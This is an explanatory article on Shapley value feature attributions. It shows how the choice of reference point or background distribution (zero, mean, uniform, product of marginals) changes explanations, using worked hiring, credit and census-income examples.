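# How the choice of baseline and background data changes Shapley value explanations

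## What a Shapley value explanation computes

A Shapley value explanation divides a machine learning model's output among its input features. Suppose a lender's model takes an applicant's income, credit score and number of recently opened accounts, and returns a default probability of 0.30. The applicant or a regulator may want to know how much of that figure comes from each feature. Feature attribution methods give each feature a signed number, called its attribution. Here the attributions might be +0.12 for the new accounts, +0.06 for the credit score and −0.02 for income. They add up to 0.16, the gap between this applicant's 0.30 and a starting level of 0.14. The starting level is the model's output for whatever the applicant is compared with, perhaps one other applicant or the average of many.

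*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) describes Shapley values as the de facto standard for explaining a model's output. It points to fraud detection and credit assessment as fields where people review the output before acting on it and want an explanation with it. The arithmetic dates from the 1950s and is undisputed, but people disagree about which inputs to use. The calculation requires the model's output when some features are absent, and a trained model has no such output. Someone has to choose values to stand in for the absent features, and different choices give different attributions for the same prediction.

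### Dividing a payoff among players

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, the study of what groups of players can achieve together. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees work that day. Any subset S of the employees is a coalition, and the value function v gives its profit, v(S). Paying each employee fairly is difficult because what one person adds to the profit depends on who else is working.

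Suppose a company with two employees, Ana and Ben, earns nothing when neither works, 40 when only Ana works, 20 when only Ben works and 100 when both work. Ana adds 40 if she arrives first and 80 if Ben is already there. Her Shapley value is the average of these marginal contributions over the possible orders of arrival, so she receives 60. Ben adds 20 if he arrives first and 60 if he arrives second, so he receives 40.

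With d players there are d! orderings. Writing pre(i, O) for the set of players who come before player i in the ordering O, the Shapley value of player i is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{O}\Big[v(\mathrm{pre}(i,O)\cup\{i\}) - v(\mathrm{pre}(i,O))\Big].$$

Many orderings put the same players ahead of i, and they all give the same marginal contribution, so it saves work to group them. If the coalition S comes before i, its members can arrive in |S|! different orders and the players after i in (d − |S| − 1)! orders. Counting orderings this way turns the average into a weighted sum over coalitions:

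$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\Big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\Big].$$

With three players, the Shapley value weights a player's contribution by 1/3 when neither of the others is present, 1/6 for each of the two cases where only one is present, and 1/3 when both are present.

The weighted sum needs v for all 2^d coalitions, which is more than a million at 20 features. Software therefore usually estimates the result, for example by averaging over a random sample of orderings. More computing time can reduce the error in this estimate, but it doesn't change the exact attribution being estimated. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) compared several Shapley-based methods and found that they gave significantly different attributions for the same input even when computed exactly, because the methods define different quantities.

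Why average over orderings at all, when one could pay people by some other rule? Lloyd Shapley's answer, published in 1953 in *A value for n-person games*, was to write down axioms that a division ought to satisfy and show that only one division satisfies them. Merrick and Taly list four. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to what the full group earns. Under the dummy axiom, a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing. Symmetry requires equal shares for two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them. Linearity concerns combined games: if a company runs two shops and its profit is the sum of theirs, each employee's share of the total must be the sum of that employee's shares in the two shops, and the same goes for weighted sums. (Shapley himself used three axioms. In the version that the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*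 entry gives, efficiency also covers dummy players: if nobody outside a group ever changes a payoff, the members of the group share everything the group earns.)

The example of Ana and Ben shows why these conditions leave only one answer. Together they earn 100, which is 40 more than the total they earn separately. So the game is the sum of three simpler games. The first pays 40 whenever Ana is present, the second pays 20 whenever Ben is present, and the third pays 40 only when both are. Ana gets all of the first payment and Ben all of the second, by the dummy and efficiency axioms. They get 20 each from the third, by symmetry and efficiency. Linearity then requires adding each player's shares, which again gives Ana 60 and Ben 40. Any game with finitely many players breaks down in the same way, into amounts (some possibly negative) that are each paid only when every member of a particular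 coalition is present.

Each step of that argument starts from the four payoffs 0, 40, 20 and 100. The uniqueness theorem guarantees exactly one division of the payoff once v(S) is given for every coalition. Shapley explicitly assumed that games are "adequately represented by their characteristic functions". "Characteristic function" is the older name for a value function.

### Turning a model into a game

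To apply the Shapley value to a model f with d features, we treat the features as players and the prediction as the payoff. The explained input, x, is the input whose prediction we want to explain. A feature is present when the model receives its value in x, so the coalition of all d features has the payoff f(x), regardless of the baseline or background data.

Calculating Shapley values also requires the model's output for coalitions that leave out some features. As Chen and colleagues put it, "Machine learning models are not coalitional games by default". A company can open with one employee missing and count the day's takings, but a trained model needs a value for every feature. A linear credit model needs an income figure to multiply by its coefficient, and a decision tree that branches on credit score needs a score to select a branch. Entering zero for income does not remove the feature,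 because it describes an applicant who earns nothing. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which introduced the widely used method SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), Lundberg and Lee (2017) note that "most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing input values".

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, identified 26 explanation methods that work by withholding features, and catalogued how each one does it. Some set the feature to zero or to a default value chosen by the user. Others blur part of an image, or average the model's output over values drawn from a distribution. Covert and colleagues require any rule for withholding features to agree with the original model when all features are present, and to give an output that doesn't depend on the values of the withheld features, but a great many rules meet both requirements.

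One way to avoid substitute values is to train a separate model on every subset of the features, but this takes a lot of computation because d features require 2^d models. Chen and colleagues also object that the extra models have no real connection to the original one, so the result hardly explains it. Another way is to train the model from the start on data with gaps, but this doesn't help explain a model already in use. Most applications therefore use substitute values for the absent features.

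The device for this is the composite input. Let r be a second input, the reference. Merrick and Taly write z(x, r, S) for the input that takes its values from x for the features in S and from r for the rest. Suppose the applicant has an income of 30,000, a credit score of 620 and five new accounts, and the reference applicant has 50,000, 700 and one. If only income is present, the composite input is 30,000, 700 and one. With no features present it is the reference itself, and with all of them present it is the applicant. The value function is the model's output on the composite input, averaged over references if there is more than one:

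$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[f(z(x,r,S))\big].$$

E is the average over references r, each weighted by its probability. Most definitions use the same probabilities for every coalition S, but in the conditional definition they depend on S.

In Shapley's games the empty coalition has a value of zero, but here v(∅) is the model's average output on the references. Merrick and Taly subtract v(∅) from every v(S) to restore the convention, which leaves the attributions unchanged because the subtraction cancels out of every marginal contribution. Efficiency requires the attributions to add up to f(x) − v(∅), so the choice of references affects their total as well as how it is divided. For the loan applicant with a predicted default probability of 0.30, the attributions add up to 0.16 if the average output on the references is 0.14, and to 0.25 if it is 0.05.

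Lundberg and Lee state that their uniqueness theorem gives a single solution only "for a given simplified input mapping", meaning a given rule that turns coalitions into model inputs. In place of the four axioms, they used three properties: local accuracy (the attributions and the starting level add up to the prediction), missingness (an absent feature gets zero) and consistency (if a model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same whatever the other inputs, that feature's attribution does not fall). *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) works through the result again with a symmetry condition that Lundberg and Lee had considered redundant, and also takes the mapping as fixed.

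Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) wrote in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that the various ways of applying the Shapley value to models give very different results, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". This goes a little too far, because for any fixed value function v, the uniqueness theorem still excludes every other way of dividing the payoff. But the theorem doesn't support the idea that a prediction has one correct set of attributions.

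Their more useful observation is that a Shapley value explanation involves two functions, the model f and the value function v. The Shapley axioms are conditions on v. The dummy axiom guarantees zero attribution to a feature that never changes v when added to any set of other features, but readers will naturally take it to mean that a feature the model never uses gets zero attribution. Whether this is also true depends on how v was constructed, and for some constructions it is false. Chen and colleagues also warn against conflating the two functions. Sundararajan and Najmi prove a uniqueness result with axioms stated for f itself, but for single reference points. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) call the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley-based attribution.

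### A hiring model with two features

Merrick and Taly use an example small enough to work out by hand. A moving company scores job applicants on two yes-or-no features: whether they are male and whether they are good lifters. A score of 1 means "hire" and 0 means "do not hire". One candidate model hires all men, and the other hires only men who are good lifters.

| Male | Good lifter | Probability | Output: hires all men | Output: hires men who lift well |
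|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The explained input is (1,1), a man who lifts well, and both models give him a score of 1. Nine in ten applicants are men, and half of all applicants are good lifters. The features are dependent because every good lifter in this population is a man.

Merrick and Taly picked these models because most people have firm views about the right attributions for them. The model that hires all men does not use lifting ability, so "good lifter" should get zero. In the other model, the two features are interchangeable and the applicant has the value 1 on both, so they should get equal attributions.

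With two features there are only two orderings, and the formula for "male" shrinks to

$$\phi_{\text{male}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{\text{male}\}) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{\text{male, lifter}\}) - v(\{\text{lifter}\})\big].$$

The formula for "good lifter" is the same with the two features exchanged. The payoff with both features present is 1 for either model, and the other payoffs depend on the references. For the model that hires all men, the output is 1 whenever "male" is present, whatever lifting ability the composite input has. When only "good lifter" is present, the output is 1 if the substitute value is "man" and 0 if it is "woman", so v({lifter}) is the share of references who are men. For the model that hires men who lift well, v({lifter}) is also the share of references who are men, v({male}) is the share who are good lifters, and v(∅) is the share who are both.

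Composite inputs can also describe people who do not exist. For example, combining the explained input's lifting ability with a female reference's sex means evaluating the model at (0,1), a woman who lifts well, which has probability zero in the table.

### Four kinds of reference

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues treat Shapley values as a family of definitions that differ in where the substitute values for absent features come from. With a single reference point, they all come from one fixed input. A uniform distribution gives every possible value of an absent feature the same weight, however rare it is in the data. The product of marginals keeps each feature's own frequencies but makes the features independent of one another. Under the marginal data distribution, the absent features take their values jointly from rows of the data, regardless of the values of the present features. Under the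 conditional distribution, they take their values only from rows that match the explained input on the present features.

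## A single reference point

The simplest way to fill in absent features is to take every substitute value from one fixed input, the reference point x′. With only one reference there is nothing to average, and the value function is a single model output,

$$v(S) = f(z(x,x',S)),$$

where z(x, x′, S) is the composite input made from x and x′. Sundararajan and Najmi call the resulting attribution Baseline Shapley, "baseline" being another word for the reference point. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), the gap between the two predictions. Chen and colleagues note that this value function can be computed exactly, because each coalition needs one run of the model and no estimate of a distribution.

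### One applicant, four references

The hiring model hires only men who lift well, so it hires the applicant (1,1). Here the reference is (0,0), a woman who does not lift well. With only "male" present, the composite input is (1,0), and with only "good lifter" present, it is (0,1). The model outputs 0 for both. The output rises to 1 only when both features are present, so the first feature in an ordering adds nothing and the second adds 1. Each feature comes second in half of the orderings, so each gets an attribution of 0.5.

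Now let the reference be (1,0), a man who does not lift well. Adding "male" changes nothing, because the reference is already male. Adding "good lifter" raises the output from 0 to 1 in either ordering. The model, applicant and prediction are the same as before, but the attributions are now 0 for "male" and 1 for "good lifter".

The same arithmetic for every possible reference, and for the model that hires all men, gives this table:

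| Reference (male, good lifter) | Hires men who lift well: male | Hires men who lift well: good lifter | Hires all men: male | Hires all men: good lifter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sarpong and Commey use the same function, the product of two features, as the running example in their survey. They regard the explanations for the baselines (0,0) and (1,0) as equally valid because they belong to different comparisons. The applicant differs from the woman who lifts poorly in two ways, neither of which would have got him the job alone. Only lifting ability separates him from the man who lifts poorly, so it accounts for the whole gap between their outcomes.

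The zeros for "male" against a male reference follow from a general rule. If x and x′ have the same value for a feature, adding that feature to a coalition changes neither the composite input nor the output, so the feature's marginal contribution is zero for every coalition. This holds for any model, however heavily it relies on the feature.

A zero attribution can therefore mean two different things, and you can't tell which from the attributions alone. Both occur in the row for (1,0). For the model that hires all men, "good lifter" gets 0 because the model never uses it, and "male" gets 0 because the applicant and the reference are both men. A value that the applicant and the reference share can also affect the attributions of other features. When the reference is a man who lifts poorly, "good lifter" gets 1 for the model that hires only men who lift well. If the applicant and the reference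 were both women, it would get 0, because that model rejects all women.

The rule causes trouble with images, where an all-black picture is a common reference. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, discuss the problem for integrated gradients, a related method that moves in a straight line from the reference to the explained input and adds up each feature's effect along the way. With a black reference, this method also gives black pixels zero, even when the model is identifying a blackbird. An all-white reference would give white pixels zero, and Lundstrom and colleagues mention a TensorFlow tutorial that averages the results for the two. The mean of many images has a similar problem. Chen and colleagues observe that it makes regions that resemble the mean look less important than they are.

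### The uniqueness theorem

Shapley's axioms are conditions on the value function v. For a single reference point, Sundararajan and Najmi restate them as conditions on the model f. Efficiency requires the attributions to sum to f(x) − f(x′), and linearity applies to weighted sums of models. Dummy requires zero attribution for any feature that f does not use. Symmetry requires equal attributions for two features that are interchangeable in f, if they have the same value as each other in x and also in x′. The hiring model's two features are interchangeable but have different values in the reference (1,0), so symmetry doesn't apply and the split of 0 and 1 is allowed.

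Only one method satisfies these four axioms when features are either present or absent, but infinitely many do, including integrated gradients, when features can take any value on a scale. Suppose the model cubes the sum of two features, the reference is (0,0) and the explained input is (5,1), so the output rises from 0 to 216. The first feature adds 125 if it comes first and 215 if it comes second, so its Baseline Shapley attribution is the average, 170, which leaves 46 for the other feature. Integrated gradients gives them 180 and 36. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, proved that the two methods agree exactly when the model is a sum of terms, each either a function of a single feature or a product in which no feature appears twice. The hiring model is a product of this kind.

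To get down to one method, Sundararajan and Najmi add two axioms:

- Affine scale invariance requires that changing a feature's unit or zero point leaves the attributions alone. A model that takes temperature as an input should give it the same attribution in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. The conversion applies to the reference as well as to the explained input, so a reference of 0 °C becomes 32 °F.
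- Demand monotonicity concerns a feature that never lowers the output when it increases. If the explained input's value for that feature goes up and everything else stays fixed, the feature's attribution must not go down.

Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies all six axioms, subject to some technical conditions. Integrated gradients fails demand monotonicity, but it has its own uniqueness result that uses an axiom of proportionality instead. This axiom requires the attributions to be proportional to the feature values when the reference is zero and the output depends only on the sum of the features. This is why the attributions came out at five to one in the example.

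The proof uses a theorem from cost sharing, the branch of economics that studies how to divide a joint bill among people with different demands. Eric Friedman and Hervé Moulin showed in 1999 that a version of the Shapley value is the only cost-sharing method with these properties. Their theorem covers only problems in which the reference is zero, the demands are not negative and the cost never falls as demands rise. Sundararajan and Najmi reduce a model to problems of this type in two steps. They first shift each feature so that its reference value is zero, and reverse its direction where the explained value would be negative, which affine scale invariance permits. If the model's output still falls as some feature rises, say by at most 3 per unit, they add 3 times the sum of all the features. Neither the new function nor the added part ever falls as a feature rises, so the theorem gives the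 attributions for each. By linearity, subtracting the added part's attributions from the new function's gives those for the original model. The argument requires a limit on how steeply the output can change, so it doesn't cover a decision tree whose output drops abruptly at a threshold.

Lundstrom and colleagues object to this kind of borrowing because cost-sharing theorems assume functions that never decrease, and machine learning models often do. In their view, this invalidates several uniqueness claims, including Sundararajan and Najmi's. Their counterexample concerns the paper that introduced integrated gradients, which applied a cost-sharing theorem without adapting it. Sundararajan and Najmi do handle decreasing models, through the subtraction just described, but their result is more open to objection over the sign of the attributions. A cost-sharing theorem can exclude methods that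 produce negative shares, since a negative share of a bill makes no sense, but a method for explaining models may well produce negative attributions. Lundstrom and colleagues repair the result for integrated gradients by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which rules out negative attributions when the function never decreases. Sun and Sundararajan had already listed a similar condition in 2011. Baseline Shapley satisfies non-decreasing positivity, and adding it to the six axioms should close the gap, so the objection seems to require another axiom rather than a different method.

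Even with that repair, the theorem doesn't determine which reference to use, because x′ is one of its inputs. All four rows of the hiring table satisfy every axiom. This didn't matter in the problems the theorem comes from, because the reference was obvious. In cost sharing, it is zero demand, which means that nobody has ordered anything. Sun and Sundararajan's main example is a manufacturer whose spending on a foreign good is the amount bought times the price times the exchange rate. From one quarter to the next, the amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90. With the earlier quarter as the reference, the increase of 86 divides into about 8.6 for the amount, 62.3 for the price and 15.1 for the exchange rate. A loan applicant has no earlier quarter to compare with, so somebody has to choose a reference.

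### Zeros, means and medians

An input of all zeros is a common choice. Chen and colleagues show what can go wrong with a linear model that uses a person's height, weight and gender. In a linear model a feature adds the same amount to every coalition, so its attribution is just

$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - x'_i),$$

where β_i is the feature's coefficient. The explained input is a man. If the data code men as 0 and women as 1, the all-zeros reference is male, and gender gets an attribution of 0. If the data code men as 1 and women as 0, the same string of zeros describes a woman, and gender gets −10. The two models make identical predictions for everyone, but one explanation suggests that being male made no difference and the other that it lowered the prediction by 10.

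Affine scale invariance applies here because swapping the codes only moves the zero point and reverses the direction. The axiom holds as long as the reference is converted too, so that a male reference coded 0 becomes a male reference coded 1. The rule "always use zeros" skips that conversion and keeps the reference at 0, which now means female. For height and weight, zero means the same thing in every unit, but it describes a person with no height or weight.

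Zero can be a sensible reference when it has a physical meaning. An air speed of zero means still air in any unit, but a category coded as zero has no such meaning. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) explains models of physical systems, such as air flow around a cylinder, and suggests zero as a baseline "if applicable", though it notes that others are in use.

Using the mean of the data as the reference solves the coding problem in Chen and colleagues' example. The man has average height and weight, so both get zero, and gender gets the same attribution under either coding. That attribution is −5 if half of the people are men. Switching from a reference of zero to the mean can also reverse the sign of an attribution. Suppose a linear credit model lowers the default probability by 0.02 for every 10,000 of income, and an applicant earns 30,000 when the average is 50,000. Income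 gets −0.06 against a reference of zero, because earning 30,000 is safer than earning nothing, but +0.04 against the mean. In a linear model, the sign reverses for every feature whose value lies between zero and the mean. Sarpong and Commey cite work on integrated gradients in which zero and mean references could give opposite signs for most features.

The mean still depends somewhat on how the data are coded. Two people who earn 20,000 and 80,000 have a mean income of 50,000, but if the model takes the logarithm of income as its input, the mean of the logarithms corresponds to 40,000. Chen and colleagues describe another difficulty, which arises with yes-or-no features. The mean gender is part male and part female, a value that never occurs in the data.

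In the hiring example, the mean applicant is (0.9, 0.5). One program might multiply the two features, and another might check whether both equal 1. The programs give the same output for every possible applicant. With the mean as the reference, the first gives attributions of 0.075 for "male" and 0.475 for "good lifter", and the second gives 0.5 for each. The difference comes entirely from how each program handles fractional values, which no applicant has.

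Amazon's cloud service, AWS, offers a tool called SageMaker Clarify that computes Shapley values. AWS's *SHAP Baselines for Explainability* suggests building an "average instance" from the mean or median of each numerical feature and the most common value of each categorical one, so that every category in the reference is a real one. The median has the added advantage of picking out the same middle person whether the model uses income or its logarithm, though the match is only approximate when the number of people is even, because two people are then in the middle. Still, the typical values of different features may not occur together in any one person.

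Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested how people respond to these references. Their 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases from five datasets in areas such as credit, fraud and maternal health. Participants saw the model's score with a bar chart of the four largest attributions, decided whether the case was risky, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing. With a zero reference, the odds of a "clear" rating were 0.57 times the average for all the explanations tested, which is a reason to avoid zeros in data like these. Part of the reason for the low clarity may be that the datasets coded categories as whole numbers, so a zero could have stood for an arbitrary category. With a mean reference, clarity was about average. The odds of a higher confidence rating were 1.49 times those with no explanation, but participants' decisions were no more accurate.

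### Choosing the reference on purpose

Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the free choice of reference can be useful, because the reference can reflect what the reader wants to know. For example, an applicant who has been refused a loan can finish high school but cannot change their age. If the reference has the applicant's own age, age gets an attribution of zero, and the whole gap between the applicant's prediction and the reference's is divided among features the applicant might change. AWS similarly advises a college that wants to explain a rejection to set demographic attributes, and anything else that nobody can act on, to the applicant's own values in the reference.

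A reference that matches the applicant on unchangeable features can hide discrimination. Suppose a model hires all men and rejects all women. If a rejected woman is compared with a female reference, the model rejects both, so every attribution is zero. If she is compared with a male reference, her sex gets −1 and accounts for the entire rejection, which is what she or her lawyer most needs to know. The matched reference suits a reader who wants advice for a future application, but not one who wants to know how the model treats different people.

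Sundararajan and Najmi concede that this freedom places an extra burden on both the person who has to select the reference and the reader, who has to work out how the numbers depend on it. For example, a bar labelled "income, +0.04" doesn't show that the comparison is with average earners, or that the bar would point the other way with a reference of zero. Sundararajan and Najmi also accept that sometimes no reference is better justified than the others, and they suggest averaging over many in those cases. Chen and colleagues go further and recommend against single reference points in general, because the choice is hard to justify and has a large effect on the result.

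Sarpong and Commey (2026) think that much of the problem lies in poor reporting. They fault researchers who don't state which baseline they used, or who present their attributions as the only correct ones, but they don't fault a method because its attributions change with the baseline. They propose a checklist on which researchers name their reference point, such as zero or the mean, explain how they chose it, and separately state the value function. Reporting a reference of zeros is of little use unless researchers also explain how they coded each feature. Chen and colleagues' two explanations gave attributions of 0 and −10 for the same man, but the baseline for both would have been reported as "zero".

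## Uniform and independent reference distributions

To average over many references, somebody has to decide how much each one counts, and these weights make up the reference distribution. Merrick and Taly prove that if the weights are the same for every coalition, each attribution is a weighted average of single-reference attributions:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{r} P(r)\,\phi_i(x,r).$$

Here φ_i(x, r) is feature i's attribution against the reference r alone, and P(r) is the weight of r. The proof uses the linearity of Shapley values: the value function is a weighted average of the single-reference value functions, so its Shapley values are the same weighted average of the single-reference Shapley values.

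Weighting the rows of the earlier single-reference table therefore gives the attributions for the model that hires only men who lift well, where P(0,1), for example, is the weight of a woman who lifts well:

$$\phi_{\text{male}} = \tfrac{1}{2}P(0,0) + P(0,1), \qquad \phi_{\text{lifter}} = \tfrac{1}{2}P(0,0) + P(1,0).$$

### Giving every value the same weight

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) used the uniform distribution in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* to replace an earlier version of their method, which retrained the model for every subset of features. They gave every combination of feature values the same weight to avoid assuming that some values matter more than others.

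One example is the expression 1 OR 1, which is true. Older explanation methods hid one feature at a time. Hiding either 1 leaves the expression true, so these methods gave both features zero. Under the uniform distribution, the expression is true for three of the four possible inputs, so the baseline is 3/4. Fixing either feature at 1 raises the average to 1, and splitting this gain of 1/4 equally gives each feature 1/8.

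With many features there are too many combinations to evaluate, so Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimate the average. They draw a random ordering of the features and a random input y. Features before feature i in the ordering take their values from the explained input, and those after it take theirs from y. They run the model twice, once with feature i's value from the explained input and once with its value from y, and record the difference. The mean difference over many draws estimates feature i's attribution. In the worst case, about 65,000 draws per feature keep 99% of estimates within 0.01 of the exact value, however many possible inputs there are.

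The method may not always use a uniform distribution. The 2010 paper assumes one, but a later paper by the same two researchers only calls for drawing values "at random", which could also mean drawing them from the data, as Merrick and Taly point out.

For the hiring model, the uniform distribution gives each of the four possible applicants a weight of 0.25. Both features get 0.125 + 0.25 = 0.375, the equal split that most people expect. Subtracting the formula for "male" from the formula for "good lifter" gives P(1,0) − P(0,1), which equals the share of men among the references minus the share of good lifters. Under the uniform distribution both shares are one half, so the difference is zero. More generally, Sundararajan and Najmi state that averaging over references preserves symmetry between two features if the reference distribution is symmetric in them.

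The equal split depends on how the company records its data. Suppose it scored lifting ability from 1 to 10, and the model counted only a 10 as good. The model could hire exactly the same people, but only one in ten uniformly drawn references would be a good lifter, so "male" would get 0.275 and "good lifter" 0.675. Giving every value equal weight is therefore an assumption about the population, and it changes whenever someone splits or merges categories.

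### A capital gain of zero

Equal weights cause a more serious problem when some values are rare in practice. Merrick and Taly show this on Adult Income, a dataset of US census records. They trained gradient-boosted decision trees on five features to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They then picked a highly educated person with a surprisingly low prediction, about 0.06, and computed the attributions under several reference distributions.

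| Reference distribution | Average prediction | Relationship | Capital gain | Education | Marital status | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.82 | 0.01 | −0.79 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| Product of marginals | 0.19 | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.08 | 0.01 |

Under the uniform distribution, capital gain accounts for nearly the whole explanation, with an attribution of −0.79. This person has a capital gain of zero, like more than 90% of the people in the dataset. A uniform draw from the range of capital gains almost never lands on exactly zero, so nearly every reference has a capital gain, often a large one, and the model predicts a high income for most of them. The attribution is correct as a comparison with such people, but it's hard to see why anyone would want that comparison.

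The uniform distribution did pick up a real pattern in the model. Merrick and Taly also drew references from the data and sorted them into five groups that gave similar attributions. In one group, with 4.4% of the references, the average prediction was 0.99 and capital gain had an attribution of −0.70. Averaged over all the data, capital gain's attribution was just −0.03, almost all of it from this group. Most references drawn from a uniform distribution resemble the people in this group.

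The result also depends on the range and scale chosen for each feature. A uniform distribution over capital gain needs an upper limit, and a higher limit shifts weight towards larger gains. Drawing the logarithm of the gain uniformly would shift weight towards smaller ones. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's formal definition avoids the problem by allowing only features with finitely many values, although their sampling procedure also accepts continuous features.

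The choice of reference distribution can also change the main reason given for rejecting a loan. Merrick and Taly explained the rejection of a high-income borrower by a model trained on data from Lending Club, an online lender. With the product of marginals, the Shapley values were 0.10 for recently opened accounts and 0.03 for address. With the uniform distribution, they were 0.03 and 0.07.

### Keeping each feature's own frequencies

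The product of marginals avoids the excess of rare values by drawing each feature with the frequencies it has in the data. It ignores any relationship between features, so the probability of a reference r is

$$P(r) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} P(R_i = r_i),$$

where P(R_i = r_i) is the share of the data with the value r_i for feature i.

The idea and the original moving-company example come from Datta, Sen and Zick's *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*. They wanted to find out whether a company rejects women because of their gender or because they can't lift heavy weights, since US discrimination law may allow the second reason as a business necessity. If men tend to lift better, hiring rates alone can't show which reason applies. In their example, the company hires 20% of women. An analyst replaces every woman's recorded gender with a random value and finds that the number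 of women hired stays the same. Randomizing lifting ability instead raises that number, so the model must be using lifting ability.

Datta and colleagues tested the approach by training models on Adult Income with and without gender as an input. For logistic regression, the correlation between gender and the model's output barely changed, from 0.218 with gender to 0.215 without it, while their own measure, quantitative input influence, fell from 0.036 to exactly zero. But for more than half of the 19,537 people they examined, no single feature had any influence on the outcome when changed alone. They therefore changed sets of features together and used the Shapley value to combine the results.

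It is less clear how Datta and colleagues drew values for a whole set of features. Merrick and Taly describe the method as a product of marginals, as do Sundararajan and Najmi, and Datta and colleagues themselves write of independent draws. But their formula for a set of features uses the set's joint distribution, which gives the marginal data distribution instead. The two versions are identical when only one feature changes.

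In the hiring example, 90% of applicants are men and 50% are good lifters. Multiplying these frequencies gives the weights in the second row:

| Reference distribution | P(0,0) | P(0,1) | P(1,0) | P(1,1) | Male | Good lifter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Product of marginals | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.075 | 0.475 |

The gap between the two features is now 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Merrick and Taly object that the product of marginals gives too little attribution to features with common values, since the model uses both features in the same way. An attribution of 0.075 to being male is reasonable if the reader wants to know what sets this applicant apart, because nearly all the other applicants are men. It is misleading as a description of the model's rule.

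Using the mean applicant as the baseline gave the same two figures when a program multiplied the features, because the mean of a product of independent features is the product of their means. But the product of marginals uses only whole values, so its attributions don't depend on how the program is written.

### A different total to divide

Treating features as independent can change the total attribution as well as how it is split between them. Sundararajan and Najmi, who call the product of marginals "contrived", give an example with a model that multiplies two yes-or-no features. The explained input is (1,1), and half of the inputs in the data are (0,0) and half are (1,1). The model predicts 1 for the explained input and 0.5 on average, so the attributions must add up to 0.5, and by symmetry each feature gets 0.25. Under the product of marginals, all four possible inputs are equally likely,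 so the average prediction falls to 0.25, the total rises to 0.75, and each feature gets 0.375.

Each feature is 1 half of the time, so the product of marginals gives all four combinations a probability of 0.25, including the two that never occur in the data. Only (1,1) has an output of 1, so the average prediction falls to 0.25. The total to divide between the features rises to 0.75, and each gets 0.375. Both attributions are 50% larger than before, although the model, the explained input and the frequencies of the individual features haven't changed.

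The same thing happens on a smaller scale in the hiring example, where the model hires half of the real applicants but only 45% of the references. Some of these references are women who lift well, though the population has none. In Merrick and Taly's case studies, treating the features as independent lowered the average prediction from 0.24 to 0.19 for Adult Income and from 151 to 141 hourly rentals for a bike-sharing model, but left it at 0.14 for Lending Club. Anyone who reports the starting level as "the average prediction" should check that it is the average over real data.

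### When the frequencies are uncertain

The product of marginals requires only the frequencies of individual features, but even these may be uncertain. A lender might know how many of last year's applicants had missed a payment but have only a rough idea of the figure for this year. Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues (2024), in *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning*, study how much an attribution can change when each frequency can take any value in a given range. They assume independent yes-or-no features and a model with a yes-or-no output.

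In their example, a model with three features x, y and z accepts an input if at most one of the features is 1. One can picture a lender that accepts applicants with no more than one of three warning signs. The explained input is an applicant with none. If p_x, p_y and p_z are the shares of the population with each sign, the attribution of z is

$$\phi_z = \tfrac{1}{6}\,p_z\,(3p_x + 3p_y - 4p_x p_y).$$

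The formulas for x and y have the same form, with the letters swapped. If p_x and p_y are both 1/2 and p_z is 3/4, z gets 0.25 while x and y get 0.1875 each, so z ranks first. If p_z is 1/4 instead, z gets about 0.08 while x and y get about 0.15 each, so z ranks last. The absence of a warning sign such as z explains more of an acceptance when the sign is common, because the applicant then differs from more people.

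No probability in the formula is raised to a power of two or higher. This holds for every model of this kind because the weight of a reference is a product with one factor per feature: p if the reference has the feature, and 1 − p if it doesn't. The attribution is a weighted sum of these products, so it is linear in each probability when the others are fixed, and its highest and lowest values are at the ends of that probability's range. Applying this to each probability in turn shows that the extremes over the whole region are at its corners, where every probability is at the top or bottom of its range.

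For example, suppose everyone in the population has sign y, p_x lies between 1/3 and 1/2, and p_z lies between 1/3 and 2/3. Checking the four corners shows that the attribution of z ranges from 5/36 (about 0.14) to 8/27 (about 0.30). Cifuentes and colleagues call this range a SHAP interval.

Finding the right corner is harder when there are many features. In the formula for z, raising p_x increases the attribution if p_y is below 3/4 and reduces it if p_y is above 3/4. The best setting for one probability depends on the others, so they can't be chosen one at a time. With n features there can be 2^n corners to check.

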